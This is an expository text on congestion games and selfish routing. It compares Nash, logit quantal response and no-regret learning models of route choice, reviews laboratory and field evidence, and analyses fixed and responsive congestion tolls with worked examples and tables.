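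The variant with B's delay at 1 reaches 4/3 exactly. Total delay there is x² + 1 − x, which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium. Steeper delays allow more waste. For delays that are polynomials of degree p with no negative coefficients, the factor is

1/(1 − p/(p + 1)^((p+1)/p)),

which is 4/3 for p = 1 and 2.15 for p = 4, the power in a delay formula that traffic engineers widely use.

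### A guarantee for logit travellers

At a logit QRE the excess cost is at most ln(n)/λ, where n is the number of routes. Putting this into the affine bound gives

C ≤ 4/3 · (C* + ln(n)/λ).

For atomic games with affine delays, the smoothness argument similarly implies that the average delay is at most 5/2 times its optimal value plus (3/2)·ln(n)/λ.

Guo, Yang and Liu (2010), in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Logit-based Stochastic User Equilibrium*, had already published a better bound for the nonatomic case. With affine delays and travellers of total mass 1, it is

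C ≤ 4/3 · (C* + k/λ), where k solves k·e^(k+1) = n − 1.

The two bounds have the same form, but k is smaller than ln(n):

| Routes n | k | ln(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 2.63 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.42 | 6.91 |

The bounds differ because k/λ is the largest excess delay that logit choice among n routes can produce, while ln(n)/λ overestimates it. The simpler bound, ln(n)/λ, is easier to remember, but there is no reason to use it for calculations.

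Even the sharper bound can be far above the true delay. In the variant, where C* = 0.75, the figures are:

| λ | Average delay | Bound with k/λ | Bound with ln(2)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.760 | 1.371 | 1.924 |
| 10 | 0.863 | 1.037 | 1.092 |
| → ∞ | → 1 | → 1 | → 1 |

As λ falls, the bounds rise but the actual delay falls. Both bounds add the effect of errors to the extra delay from selfish routing, and don't account for the possibility that errors reduce that delay.

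### When errors help

In the variant, errors reduce the delay caused by selfish routing. Too many people take A at the Nash equilibrium, and anyone who takes B by mistake makes A quicker for everybody else. With λ = 10, the delay on A drops from 1 to 0.837, while people on B still have a delay of 1. Completely random choice produces the optimum, but only because the best split happens to be even.

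Logit errors always pull the traffic on two routes towards an even split, which can raise the average delay as easily as lower it. Suppose B's delay is 0.3. The Nash equilibrium puts 30% of the traffic on A, twice the optimal 15%, and errors increase that share further. The average delay is 0.3 at the Nash equilibrium, 0.321 for λ = 10, 0.374 for λ = 1 and 0.4 for λ = 0.

If delays do not depend on traffic, errors can only do harm, because there is no overcrowding to relieve. Guo and colleagues construct an example with ten parallel routes, one with a delay of 1 and nine with a delay of 1.819. With λ = 2.565, only 47.6% of travellers take the quick route, and the average delay is 1.429 instead of 1. Their bound holds with equality in this example, where the factor 4/3 drops out because delays are constant. The bound is generally not tight when there is both congestion and error.

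All of these comparisons count a trip on B as a loss. If travellers choose B because they like it, the planner should also count what they gain from it. Guo and colleagues do this by adding (1/λ) Σ xₚ ln xₚ to total delay, which gives the total as travellers perceive it. They show that, if delays are affine, selfish choice raises this perceived total above its minimum by at most a quarter of the actual total delay. In the variant with λ = 10, the perceived total is 0.819 at the QRE and 0.681 at its minimum, where travellers again split evenly. The loss is 0.138, within the limit of 0.216. If people instead take B by mistake, the loss is 0.863 − 0.75 = 0.113. A planner who doesn't know why people deviate from the quickest route therefore can't tell exactly how large the loss is, even with perfect traffic counts.

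Random demand is a different kind of noise. Wang, Doan and Chen (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Non-atomic Congestion Games with Stochastic Demands*, study travellers who know how total traffic varies but not how heavy it will be today. In the variant, suppose total traffic has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of θ. Their equilibrium still sends everyone to A, and its expected total delay is

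4(1 + θ²)²/(3 + 4θ²)

times the optimum. This is 4/3 for θ = 0, but about 1.56 for θ = 0.5, and it grows without limit as θ rises. The result depends on how travellers average their delays. Wang and colleagues have them compare expected delays over days, and on that measure A is no slower than B. Busy days contain more trips, though, so for θ = 0.5 the average delay per trip on A is 1.25, while B takes 1. Averaged over trips, these travellers have a regret of 0.25, and the 4/3 bound with regret included still holds.

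### Queues that carry over

The smoothness argument relies on each day being a separate copy of the same game. Gaitonde and Tardos (2023), in *The Price of Anarchy of Strategic Queuing Systems*, study a setting where this fails and where no-regret play has a weaker guarantee than equilibrium play. Packets arrive at random at several queues. In each step, every queue that has a packet sends its oldest one to a server of its choice. Each server tries to process the oldest packet it receives and succeeds with a fixed probability. Unprocessed packets return to their queues and add to the load in later steps.

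Here the measure of performance is whether the backlog stays under control. A central scheduler would need enough capacity to handle the arrivals, and selfish queues need some to spare:

- If each queue patiently minimises its own long-run backlog, and the queues are at equilibrium, they need enough capacity for a scheduler to handle e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the actual arrivals.
- If the queues are no-regret learners who count only the packets cleared in the current step, they need enough for twice the actual arrivals.

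Neither factor can be lowered in general. The first arises because the queues don't coordinate. If many queues choose at random among equally many identical servers, about 1/e of the servers, or 37%, receive nothing in a given step, so the system does only 63% of the work it could.

An example with ten queues shows where the factor of 2 comes from. One server always succeeds, and nine others succeed 10% of the time. A packet arrives at each queue in 15% of steps. Total capacity is 1.9 packets per step and arrivals are 1.5, so a scheduler could keep up. But if every queue always uses the fast server, each gets a packet through in about 10% of steps, the same rate it would get from a slow server of its own. The queues therefore have no regret, even though their backlogs grow forever. A patient player would also consider that a packet that fails at a slow server gets older and so gains priority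 at the fast one later. The player therefore loses little by trying the slow servers, and doing so relieves the crowding at the fast one.

These factors should not be applied to roads, where drivers do not gain priority by waiting longer. But the example shows that low regret can be a poor standard of sensible behaviour when current choices affect later conditions.

### Should anyone expect the worst case?

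In the example with three drivers and six roads, the bad equilibrium holds only if each driver is certain that the other two will take their long routes. Suppose the other two take them with probabilities q and r. A driver's delay is then 4 − 2q − 2r higher on the long route than on the short one. This difference is zero when q and r are both 1 and positive otherwise. If everyone takes the long route 90% of the time, the difference is 0.4.

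Under multiplicative weights based on expected delays, if the probability of taking the long route starts below 1, it falls every day and the drivers end up at the optimum. Logit players also avoid the bad equilibrium. With λ = 1, each takes the long route about 2% of the time, and the average delay is 2.13. The no-regret condition alone does not rule out the bad equilibrium, because drivers who always take the long route have zero regret.

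Piliouras and colleagues prove that this fragility is typical. The pure equilibria that make the standard atomic bounds tight are unstable under natural learning rules, and almost no starting point leads to them. They also object to using a ratio at all. In the example of two drivers on identical roads, subtracting 0.99 from every delay means that a road takes 0.01 with one driver and 1.01 with two. The drivers' incentives don't change, so learners behave as before. But the average delay is now 0.01 if the drivers separate and 0.51 if they choose by coin toss, so the ratio rises from 1.5 to 51. Piliouras and colleagues show that if affine delays can have a negative constant term, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even if every delay that can occur is positive.

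Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, reach a related conclusion without assuming any learning rule. They take the extra cost each player would incur by switching alone from their equilibrium choice to their choice in the optimum, add this up over all players, and divide by the social cost at the equilibrium. They call the result the stability margin. In any game that attains the worst-case price of anarchy, this margin is zero and every player is indifferent between the two choices, as in the three-driver example. This also holds in games with tolls, provided each road's toll depends only on conditions on that road.

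A positive margin improves the bound. If the margin is S, the hypothetical switches cost (1 + S)·C in total, so for affine delays without tolls the smoothness inequality becomes

(1 + S)·C ≤ (5/3)·C* + (1/3)·C, or C ≤ (5/3)/(2/3 + S) · C*.

The factor falls from 2.5 for S = 0 to 2.17 for S = 0.1 and 1.67 for S = 1/3, so players who strongly prefer their equilibrium choices must be at a fairly efficient equilibrium. Hill and colleagues note that bounds derived this way are not tight, and they give a linear program that improves on them in some cases.

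Worst-case bounds can be defended as limits rather than forecasts. Roughgarden writes that a bound on the price of anarchy "obviates the need to predict a single outcome". None of the instability results refutes the 5/2 bound, which remains true even if traffic never comes near it and applies even when nobody knows the players' learning rule.

This defence works for someone who wants to know how bad delays could get. It does not help a planner choose between two road designs by their worst-case ratios, since the ranking may depend on equilibria that drivers would leave if they had the slightest doubt. The planner needs to predict what travellers will actually do, and so has to commit to a learning rule or a level of noise. The planner can also meet the objection about ratios by reporting the difference in minutes, since the coin toss adds 0.5 to each driver's delay compared with separating,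 whether or not anyone subtracts 0.99.

### Who bears the delay

A bound on total delay does not determine how that delay is divided among travellers. Suppose that B, with a delay of 1/2, is the only route until A opens, and that a quarter of travellers switch to A at once. They have a delay of 1/4, everyone else still has 1/2, and total delay is 7/16, the lowest possible. As the others learn, they move to A until both routes have a delay of 1/2. The early switchers lose their advantage, and nobody else gains. In this example, slow learning by the others keeps total delay lower, but only the fast learners benefit.

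*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates such differences with 200 commuters, half from each of two starting points. Each commuter keeps a running estimate of the cost of every route, usually takes the one with the lowest estimate, and sometimes tries one at random. The learning rate determines how much one trip changes the estimate.

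The first network is a version of Braess's paradox, where a new link raises total delay at the Nash equilibrium from 300 to 400. When all commuters learned at the same rate, total delay settled between these two values, and neither group did consistently better. When one group learned faster, total delay was similar, but the faster group had shorter trips through the end of the simulation. The gap was widest when one group learned five times as fast as the other.

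The second network is a simplified Amsterdam metro, with commuters from the west and the east travelling to the central station. Here the Nash equilibrium is optimal at every stage, so the price of anarchy is 1 and gives no warning of trouble. The equilibrium analysis even predicts that new lines reduce inequality:

| Network | Total cost at equilibrium | Gap between the groups' average costs |
|---|---|---|
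| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.00 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.75 |
| With a hypothetical West–Amstel line | 6,648 | 4.52 |

Learning commuters did not always achieve this. With the North–South line, total cost eventually fell to the optimum, but if the eastern group learned faster, western commuters ended up with longer trips than at the Nash equilibrium. With the West–Amstel line added, some combinations of learning rates left total cost above the optimum even after behaviour settled.

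Michailidis and colleagues use learning rates to represent unequal access to information, time and money, citing evidence that wealthier people explore more. They did not measure how fast real commuters learn. The simulated commuters also explore less over time, so some may stop testing a route before it becomes the better choice. Part of slow learners' lasting disadvantage may therefore come from how the learning rule reduces exploration, and it might shrink if they kept trying alternatives.

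## Which assumption fits how people choose routes?

In laboratory experiments, average traffic usually ends up close to the Nash equilibrium. But people keep switching routes long after the averages have settled, and some switch far more often than others. Nash equilibrium therefore predicts average flows well but is a poor description of individuals, whose choices look more like learning. Quantal response is harder to judge because it often predicts nearly the same averages as Nash equilibrium.

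### Data that cannot separate the models

In the two-route example without a toll, Nash equilibrium and logit QRE both put half of the traffic on A, whatever λ is. Travellers whose regret vanishes also come close to that split almost every day. An observer who counted 50% on A every day for a year could not tell which model was right or estimate λ.

Changing a route's toll or delay can help distinguish Nash from logit behaviour. With a toll of 1/4 on A, the Nash share falls to 25%, while the logit share is 32% for λ = 10 and 45% for λ = 1. A single count may still mislead. Suppose travellers make no errors but treat a unit of toll as only 0.7 units of delay. They settle where x + 0.7/4 = 1/2, which also puts about 32% on A. To distinguish this weighting of the toll from noisy choice, the observer could remove the toll and count again when B's delay drops to 0.3. Error-free travellers would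 then produce the Nash share of 30%, while the logit share for λ = 10 would be 36%.

Averages also hide swings like those that occur when learners take large steps, so an experiment has to record daily flows and individual choices as well as averages.

### Two roads, 200 rounds

In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues ran 12 sessions in Bonn, each with 18 people who chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2n on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of people on that road. Shorter trips earned more money. At every pure Nash equilibrium, 12 people take the main road, 6 take the side road, and each trip takes 30. After each round, participants in half of the sessions saw only their own travel time, while those in the other half saw the times on both roads.

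The average number of people on the side road was 5.98 in the first group of sessions and 6.06 in the second, almost exactly the equilibrium number. But the number on the side road kept fluctuating until the end of every session, and about a quarter of the participants changed roads from one round to the next. Seeing both travel times reduced the fluctuations only slightly.

One possible explanation is that people were randomising. The game has a symmetric mixed equilibrium in which everyone takes the main road with probability 0.682. Selten and colleagues rejected this explanation because the equilibrium predicts too few people on the side road and 72% more road changes than they observed.

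Logit QRE can match the average of 6 people on the side road. Suppose everyone takes the main road with probability 2/3. A participant then expects a trip of 6 + 2(1 + 17 × 2/3) = 30.67 on the main road and 12 + 3(1 + 17 × 1/3) = 32 on the side road. For this difference of 1.33 to make participants twice as likely to choose the main road, λ must be ln(2)/1.33 = 0.52.

| | Average number on side road | Standard deviation | Road changes per round |
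|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 6.02 | 1.73 | 4.5 |
| Pure Nash equilibrium, repeated | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric mixed Nash equilibrium | 5.72 | 1.98 | 7.8 |
| Logit QRE, λ = 0.52 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 8.0 |

The match in the first column is weak evidence for QRE, because QRE can fit any average between 5.72 and 9 with a suitable λ. The last column is evidence against QRE, because logit players who choose independently each round would switch routes far more often than these participants did.

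Stable preferences for one road, which would reduce switching, don't fully explain the data either. Someone who takes the side road with a fixed probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of people there, and changes roads with probability 2p(1 − p). If everyone chose independently in this way, the number of road changes per round would be twice the variance, even if p differed between people. The observed variance of about 3.0 implies about 6 changes per round, but participants made only 4.5. All 12 sessions had fewer changes than this calculation predicts. Participants' choices must therefore have depended on earlier rounds or on one another's choices, which a static model with independent errors does not allow.

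Selten and colleagues found two patterns in how people responded to past trips. About 44% of participants clearly tended to leave a road after a bad trip. Another 14% did the opposite, presumably because they expected others to leave the crowded road. The remaining 42% fitted neither pattern clearly. People who changed roads more often earned less in every session.

A simple reinforcement model reproduced much of this. Its players can take the main road, take the side road, or follow either of the two responses to the last trip. The more a strategy has earned, the more often they use it. Selten and colleagues tried 12,100 combinations of starting weights, and only one kept all six of their summary measures within the range observed in the 12 sessions. But they chose the weights using the same data, so the result describes the experiment more than it tests the model.

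The fluctuations added little to participants' travel time. When 6 + d people take the side road, the 18 trips take 540 − 6d + 5d² in total, so the observed swings raised the average trip time from 30 to about 30.8. Someone who had always taken the same road would have averaged about 30 at best. Average regret was therefore below 1, or about 3% of the trip time. As the theory predicts, regret can be low while the swings continue, and people may have had little reason to settle on one road for such small savings.

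### Braess networks in the laboratory

A harder test of the Nash assumption is whether people follow it even when the outcome is worse for everyone. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested this with networks that exhibit Braess's paradox. In one of their experiments, groups of 18 used a network with two routes, where each person's equilibrium cost is 300. Adding a free link between the routes raises that cost to 360. Over 40 rounds with the link, average choices slowly approached the equilibrium in which everyone uses it, even though participants' earnings fell sharply. The order in which groups played the two networks made no difference.

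This result is weaker evidence for equilibrium than it seems. The new route replaces a link that always costs 210 with one that costs at most 180, so it is at least 30 cheaper than either old route whatever the other participants do. Participants didn't need correct beliefs about anyone else to choose it. Logit players with a high λ and learners with low regret would also end up choosing it.

Gisches and Rapoport (2012), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, used a network without this shortcut, in which two free links add two new routes to four old ones. At equilibrium everyone takes a new route and pays 240, but a traveller who moved to a suitable old route would pay only slightly more, 250. Whether the new routes are better depends on how many others use them. Ten groups of 18 students played 60 rounds with the new links and then 60 without them. After each round, five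 groups saw everyone's choices ("public" information), and the other five saw only how many people had shared their route and what they had earned ("private" information).

| Last 10 rounds | Equilibrium | Public information | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the two new routes | 18 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Earnings per round with the new links | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Earnings per round without them | 100 | 90.6 | 95.2 |

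The paradox occurred in both conditions, since people earned far more after the links were removed. Deviations from equilibrium raised earnings where the equilibrium was inefficient and lowered them where it was the best possible outcome. Over all 60 rounds with the links, people with private information learned more slowly and earned 11% more.

Individuals differed too much for a single error rate to describe them. With public information, people still took old routes on about 12% of trips in the last 10 rounds. If each of the 90 participants had independently had a 12% chance of doing so on every trip, about 24 would have avoided the old routes completely and about 10 would have taken them more than twice. The actual numbers were 43 and 30. A single λ may still predict the average flow, but not how the "errors" are distributed across people. Some of these choices may not have been errors.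 Gisches and Rapoport suggest that people may have stayed on the old routes to encourage others to follow, which would have left everyone better off.

### Fitting a learning rule to people

If choices depend on the past, an analyst can try to estimate how. Lam, Krichene and Bayen did this in 2016 with an online routing game, which *Continuous and Discrete Dynamics For Online Learning and Convex Optimization* (Krichene, 2016) describes in detail. Ten anonymous players played 25 rounds. Each controlled one population's traffic, used sliders to divide it among several routes, and then saw the cost of every one. The researchers assumed that players followed multiplicative weights and estimated each player's step size η.

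With two routes, η is the drop in the log odds of taking a route divided by how much slower that route was. In the earlier example, the share on A fell from 0.8 to 0.748 after a day when A was slower by 0.3. The log odds of taking A fell from 1.39 to 1.09, a drop of 0.3, so η = 0.3/0.3 = 1. With more routes, there may be no η that reproduces the new split exactly. Krichene then uses the η whose predicted split is closest to the actual one, and proves that finding it is a convex problem.

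After some early experimentation, the players stayed close to equilibrium until round 22, when one player's abrupt change pushed traffic away from it and others responded with large changes. The fitted splits followed the actual ones closely, but this is a weak test when the analyst estimates a new η for every round, because with only two routes, some η would perfectly fit any move towards the quicker one.

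Forecasts are a better test, and Krichene predicted players' choices one to seven rounds ahead. Estimating the step size η separately for each round worked best for the next round but quickly became unreliable after that. A step size that shrinks over time, with two parameters per player, did best overall. However, Krichene compared only ways of estimating η. Once play is near equilibrium, predicting no change could also work well, so the results do not establish that the learning model is better than simpler alternatives.

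In 10 updates, about 4% of the total, players moved traffic towards higher-cost routes. Half of the players did this at least once. One of them reduced the share on the lowest-cost route from 31% to 29% and raised the share on a higher-cost one from 20% to 25%. Multiplicative weights cannot produce such a move for any positive η. The player may have been experimenting or made a mistake, and a realistic model would need to allow for both.

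### Inferring preferences without assuming Nash play

In these experiments, the researchers set the costs and knew what the participants were paid for. On a real toll road, the analyst sees what drivers choose but not how much they value their time. Analysts usually assume Nash play and work out which preferences would make the observed choices optimal. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that people have low regret.

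Suppose a toll road saves a driver 10 minutes a day and costs $3, and the driver takes it on 95% of days. Let v be the value, in dollars, that the driver places on a minute. If v is above 0.30, the driver should always have paid, and their regret is 0.05 × (10v − 3) per day. If v is below 0.30, they should never have paid, and their regret is 0.95 × (3 − 10v) per day. An analyst who allows a regret of up to $0.10 a day can conclude that v is between $0.29 and $0.50. For a driver who takes the toll road on only 5% of days, the range is $0.10 to $0.31.

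The analyst generally doesn't know how much regret to allow, so Nekipelov and colleagues look for every pair of value and regret that is consistent with the observed choices. They call these pairs the rationalizable set. In the search advertising auctions they study, this set is convex and fairly easy to compute. Dropping the Nash assumption reduces statistical precision only slightly, since their error bound shrinks almost as fast with more data as the bound for an equilibrium-based method.

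They applied the method to Microsoft's advertising auctions and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated value. Some listings had almost no regret, but most had clearly positive regret, which suggested that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them. But nobody observes an advertiser's true value, so we cannot use these data to check whether the estimates are correct.

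An analyst who needs a single number can take the value with the lowest regret, which Hartline also singles out, but this can discard information. In the toll example, the lowest-regret value is $0.30 for both drivers, even though one nearly always pays the toll and the other almost never does.

Researchers can check the method with experiments in which they assign the values. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied it to 120 people in an advertising auction, trying every whole-number value from 1 to 60. The method produced a unique estimate for all but one bidder. Nisan and Noti, who ran the experiment, found the estimates at least as accurate as those from equilibrium methods. But people with low values tended to bid too much, so the low-regret assumption fit them less well.

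In 2017, Nisan and Noti proposed a "quantal regret" method, which assumes that people are more likely to make a sequence of choices if it has lower regret. The analyst uses the whole range of possible values instead of only the one with the lowest regret. For example, suppose the analyst of the toll road starts with all positive values of v equally likely, weights each by e^(−10 × regret), and takes the average. The estimate is now about $0.49 for the driver who usually pays and $0.19 for the one who rarely does. Nisan and Noti tested their method on the auction data and on experiments with simple two-player games, and found it more accurate than both the Nash-based and the lowest-regret estimates. Neither test involved route choice, and drivers who repeat a trip out of habit may behave differently from bidders.

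### Commuters in Singapore

Field data show how strong such habits can be. In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) reconstructed the morning school trips of 15,875 Singapore students, who carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. Of the 9,352 students with at least two recorded trips, 62% always used the same main form of transport, and about 94% of those students also kept to the same route.

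This is much less switching than in the Bonn experiment. Habits this strong would help keep traffic stable. But four days is a short time, and a student who takes the bus or gets a lift from a parent may have little choice of route.

To estimate regret, Monnot and colleagues compared each student with the fastest one who lived nearby, attended the same school, left within the same 20-minute window and used the same type of transport, private or public. They call the difference in travel time "imitation-regret". The fastest students have zero imitation-regret by definition. Among the rest, the mean was about 6 minutes and the median was 4 minutes 40 seconds. The average trip took about 29 minutes.

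These figures measure imitation-regret, which differs from regret in the theory. It tends to be larger because it compares each trip with whichever trip turned out fastest that day, rather than with one fixed route. However, it also ignores routes that no comparable student used, which tends to lower it.

Imitation-regret also includes bad luck. Suppose two students take the same route, and their travel times are independent and normally distributed, with the same average and a standard deviation of 5.3 minutes. The slower student then takes 6 minutes longer on average, although neither could have chosen a better route. Many of the comparison groups were nearly this small, averaging two or three trips each, so chance could account for a large part of the measured regret.

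Another result has the same problem. In 113 of the 230 groups that appeared on more than one day, the same student was fastest every time, which Monnot and colleagues interpret as a degree of consistency. With two students and two days, chance alone would produce this result half the time.

People may also choose routes for reasons other than speed. In nearly 80% of about 1,400 groups that included both public and private transport, the fastest traveller went by car. Students on buses and trains took about 8.5 minutes longer than the fastest car user. Their choice is hardly a mistake if their family has no car or wants to save money. Monnot and colleagues mention cost, air conditioning and travelling with friends as possible reasons to choose a slower route.

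They also estimated that recorded trips took 1.34 times as long as trips in free-flowing traffic, which puts an upper limit on the price of anarchy for this sample. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, an earlier paper by Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), put the price of anarchy itself between 1.11 and 1.22. Both figures are far below the worst case of 2.15 for typical road delay formulas. But they don't favour any one model of behaviour, since Nash players, learners and logit travellers could all produce delays in this range.

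### Where evidence is thin

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from students in groups of 18, where each person noticeably affects the others. In Bonn, one more person on the side road added 3 to the travel time of everyone on it, or a tenth of the equilibrium time. *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022) uses a design closer to real traffic, in which one participant at a time chooses among three routes alongside many simulated travellers.

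*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared QRE with coarse correlated equilibrium as models of how people drive in traffic. It built a traffic simulator whose drivers approximate a logit QRE and tested it on recorded driving data. The simulator's predictions of drivers' actions scored 18% better than those of a simulator based on coarse correlated equilibrium. The score heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something a driver actually did, so it favours models with a realistic amount of noise. The study did not test route choice, and how someone drives in traffic is weak evidence of whether they would change route to save five minutes.

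The Singapore data cover real trips, but no toll or road closure changed the costs in a known way during the four days. Without such a change, an analyst cannot tell whether a student on a slower route has made a mistake, has a reason to prefer that route, or has not yet found a better one.

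## Which tolls are right when players learn or make errors?

In the two-route example, a toll of 1/4 on A produces the best split if travellers are at a Nash equilibrium, and the same toll is right for learners with low regret. Logit travellers react less to the toll. Whether the planner should charge them more depends on whether they make mistakes or have preferences that the delays don't measure.

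### A guarantee for learners

Suppose every road has an affine delay c(y) = sy + f, and let y* be its load when social cost is at its minimum, C*. The fixed marginal-cost toll on the road is then s·y*. Fudenberg and He prove that with these tolls,

C − C* ≤ excess cost,

where the excess cost includes tolls. To see why, note that the total delay on a road is sy² + fy, which differs from its value at the optimum by

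s(y² − y*²) + f(y − y*) = (sy + f + s·y*)(y − y*).

The first factor on the right is the current delay plus the toll. Summed over all roads, C − C* therefore equals travellers' current total delay and tolls, minus the total if they were spread over routes as in the optimum while each road's delay and toll stayed the same. This second total is at least as large as it would be if everyone took a route with the lowest delay plus toll, so C − C* is at most the excess cost.

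The argument also works when traffic changes from day to day. The optimal flow uses the same routes every day, so its average cost is at least that of the best fixed routes in hindsight. Average social cost therefore exceeds C* by at most the travellers' average regret, including tolls. Without tolls, low regret guarantees only that average social cost is at most 4/3 of C*.

In the two-route example, the loss on any day is (x − 1/4)². If the share on A alternates between 15% and 35%, the average loss and average regret are both 0.01. If 35% take A every day, the loss is still 0.01, but the regret is 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035.

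Small errors in the tolls do limited harm. Fudenberg and He show that the bound on the loss rises by at most twice the largest error in any route's total toll. The true loss can be much smaller. With a toll of 0.3 instead of 0.25, Nash travellers put 20% of the traffic on A, and the loss is 0.0025, compared with a bound of 0.1.

The proof needs affine delays, because for delays that curve upwards the product above understates the difference in total delay. A responsive toll avoids this restriction. The slope of y·c(y) at the current load is c(y) + y·c′(y), which is the delay plus the responsive toll. If y·c(y) is convex, it lies above its tangent, so

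C − C* ≤ Σ [c(y) + y·c′(y)](y − y*),

and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

### Travellers who never try the road

The low-regret condition can fail in Fudenberg and He's example of newcomers who expect a delay of 3/4 on A. With the toll of 1/4, they expect a first trip on A to cost 1, compared with 1/2 on B. Nobody tries A if their effective patience β is below 1/2, up from 1/3 without the toll. Total delay then stays at 1/2, and the toll raises no revenue.

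The inequality still holds in this case, but the bound it gives is loose. Because A is empty, every traveller could save 1/4 by switching to it and paying only the toll. The excess cost is therefore 1/4, four times the actual loss of 1/16.

The toll also makes A harder to discover. Without it, a newcomer needs three trips in a row without delay before A looks better than B. With it, they need nine, because the expected delay after n such trips is 3/(4 + n), which must fall below 1/4. Very patient travellers make enough trips anyway, and as β approaches 1 the share on A approaches 1/4. Travellers who think only about today's trip would need a subsidy of more than 1/4 to try A. The right toll for experienced commuters can therefore be wrong on a new road.

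### Fixed and responsive tolls under multiplicative weights

At a Nash equilibrium, a fixed toll of 1/4 and a responsive toll of x give the same split. Their effects differ when travellers learn by multiplicative weights with a fixed step size η. Each day, the log odds of taking A fall by η times the amount by which A's cost exceeds B's. Near the optimal share of 1/4, raising the share by d raises the log odds by about 16d/3.

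With the fixed toll, the cost difference is x + 1/4 − 1/2 = d, so the next day's deviation is

d′ ≈ (1 − 3η/16)d.

With the responsive toll, the difference is 2x − 1/2 = 2d, because an extra traveller on A raises both the delay and the toll. The deviation becomes

d′ ≈ (1 − 3η/8)d.

The equilibrium is stable if the factor multiplying d is above −1. This requires η below 32/3 with the fixed toll and below 16/3 with the responsive toll.

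| Toll on A | Stable for η below | Share on A with η = 6 | Average delay with η = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Settles at 50% | 0.500 |
| Fixed, 1/4 | 10.7 | Settles at 25% | 0.438 |
| Responsive, x | 5.3 | Alternates between 40% and 10% | 0.461 |

The fixed toll makes traffic more stable than no toll, since a given change in log odds moves fewer people when the split is uneven. With η = 10, the untolled swings described earlier had an average delay of 0.626. The fixed toll replaces them with a steady 25% on A and cuts the average delay by 0.189, rather than the 0.0625 predicted from Nash equilibrium.

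The responsive toll causes instability only because it reacts at once. If the planner instead moves the toll one-tenth of the way towards its value for the current load each day, the equilibrium is stable for η up to about 11.3, slightly higher than with the fixed toll. The planner also doesn't need to know the optimal split in advance.

### Evolutionary implementation

The case for responsive tolls depends on what the planner knows. In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, Sandholm considers a planner who knows how each road's delay depends on its load but not how many people want to travel. The planner sees only total traffic, so tolls can't depend on who is driving. Sandholm looks for tolls that lead people to the efficient flow under any reasonable process of adjustment, whatever the demand. He calls this evolutionary implementation.

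Sandholm makes only weak assumptions about behaviour. Traffic changes smoothly in continuous time, routes with lower costs tend to gain travellers, and the flow stops changing only at a Nash equilibrium. Under responsive marginal-cost tolls, social cost is the potential of the tolled game, so any process that meets these conditions lowers it. Sandholm proves that traffic reaches the efficient flow from any starting point if the total delay on each road is strictly convex in its load. He extends the result to people who can decide not to travel. The continuous-time version of multiplicative weights violates one of the conditions, because a route that starts empty stays empty, but he shows that it also converges if every route starts with some traffic.

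These results are consistent with the oscillations above because nobody can overshoot in continuous time, so a steeper reaction only speeds up convergence. Sandholm also proves that fixed tolls, set at their values in the efficient flow, are globally stable under the same dynamics. He prefers responsive tolls because the planner can't calculate the fixed ones without knowing demand. He suggests using responsive tolls until traffic settles, then fixing them at the level they have reached.

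Fixed tolls can become outdated when conditions change. Suppose roadworks raise B's delay from 0.5 to 0.8. The best share on A is now 40%, and Nash travellers reach it under the responsive toll. Under the old fixed toll of 1/4, 55% take A, and the average delay is 0.6625 instead of 0.64. Electronic tolling, which Singapore introduced in 1998, lets operators vary charges with traffic.

Sandholm's tolls need not leave travellers worse off. He describes a family of tolls that produce the same flow but raise different amounts of money. In the two-route example, one of these schemes, at the optimal split, charges each traveller on A 3/16 and pays each traveller on B 1/16. The difference is still 1/4, so Nash travellers still choose the best split. A quarter of them pay 3/16 and three-quarters receive 1/16, so the scheme breaks even. Each traveller's total cost, including the toll or subsidy, is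 7/16, compared with 1/2 without tolls. This works because the number of travellers is fixed. If people could choose whether to travel, subsidising B would attract extra trips.

If travellers' cost functions differ, no workable toll gives the game a potential, according to *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025). The paper still constructs an adaptive toll that makes the social optimum globally stable under the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. Slow information is less of an obstacle than differences between travellers. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications* (Hankins, Certório and colleagues, 2025) shows that broad classes of learning rules still converge, under technical conditions, when people respond to smoothed or approximately delayed payoffs. This result is also in continuous time, so it does not guarantee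 convergence when people make large daily adjustments.

### What logit travellers do

Now suppose that travellers choose by the logit formula with λ = 4. With a toll on A, the share x solves

ln(x/(1 − x)) = −4(x + toll − 1/2).

Perceived cost in the table below is the measure introduced earlier, which counts the random terms in the logit model as real benefits. This measure excludes tolls.

| Toll on A | Share on A | Average delay | Perceived cost |
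|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.327 |
| Fixed, 1/4 | 0.376 | 0.453 | 0.288 |
| Responsive, x | 0.335 | 0.445 | 0.285 |
| Fixed, 0.525 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.297 |

The fixed toll of 1/4 is not the best on either measure. It equals the marginal cost at a split of one quarter, which these travellers do not reach. The responsive toll rises until it matches the marginal cost of the actual traffic, and a fixed toll of 0.335 would have the same effect.

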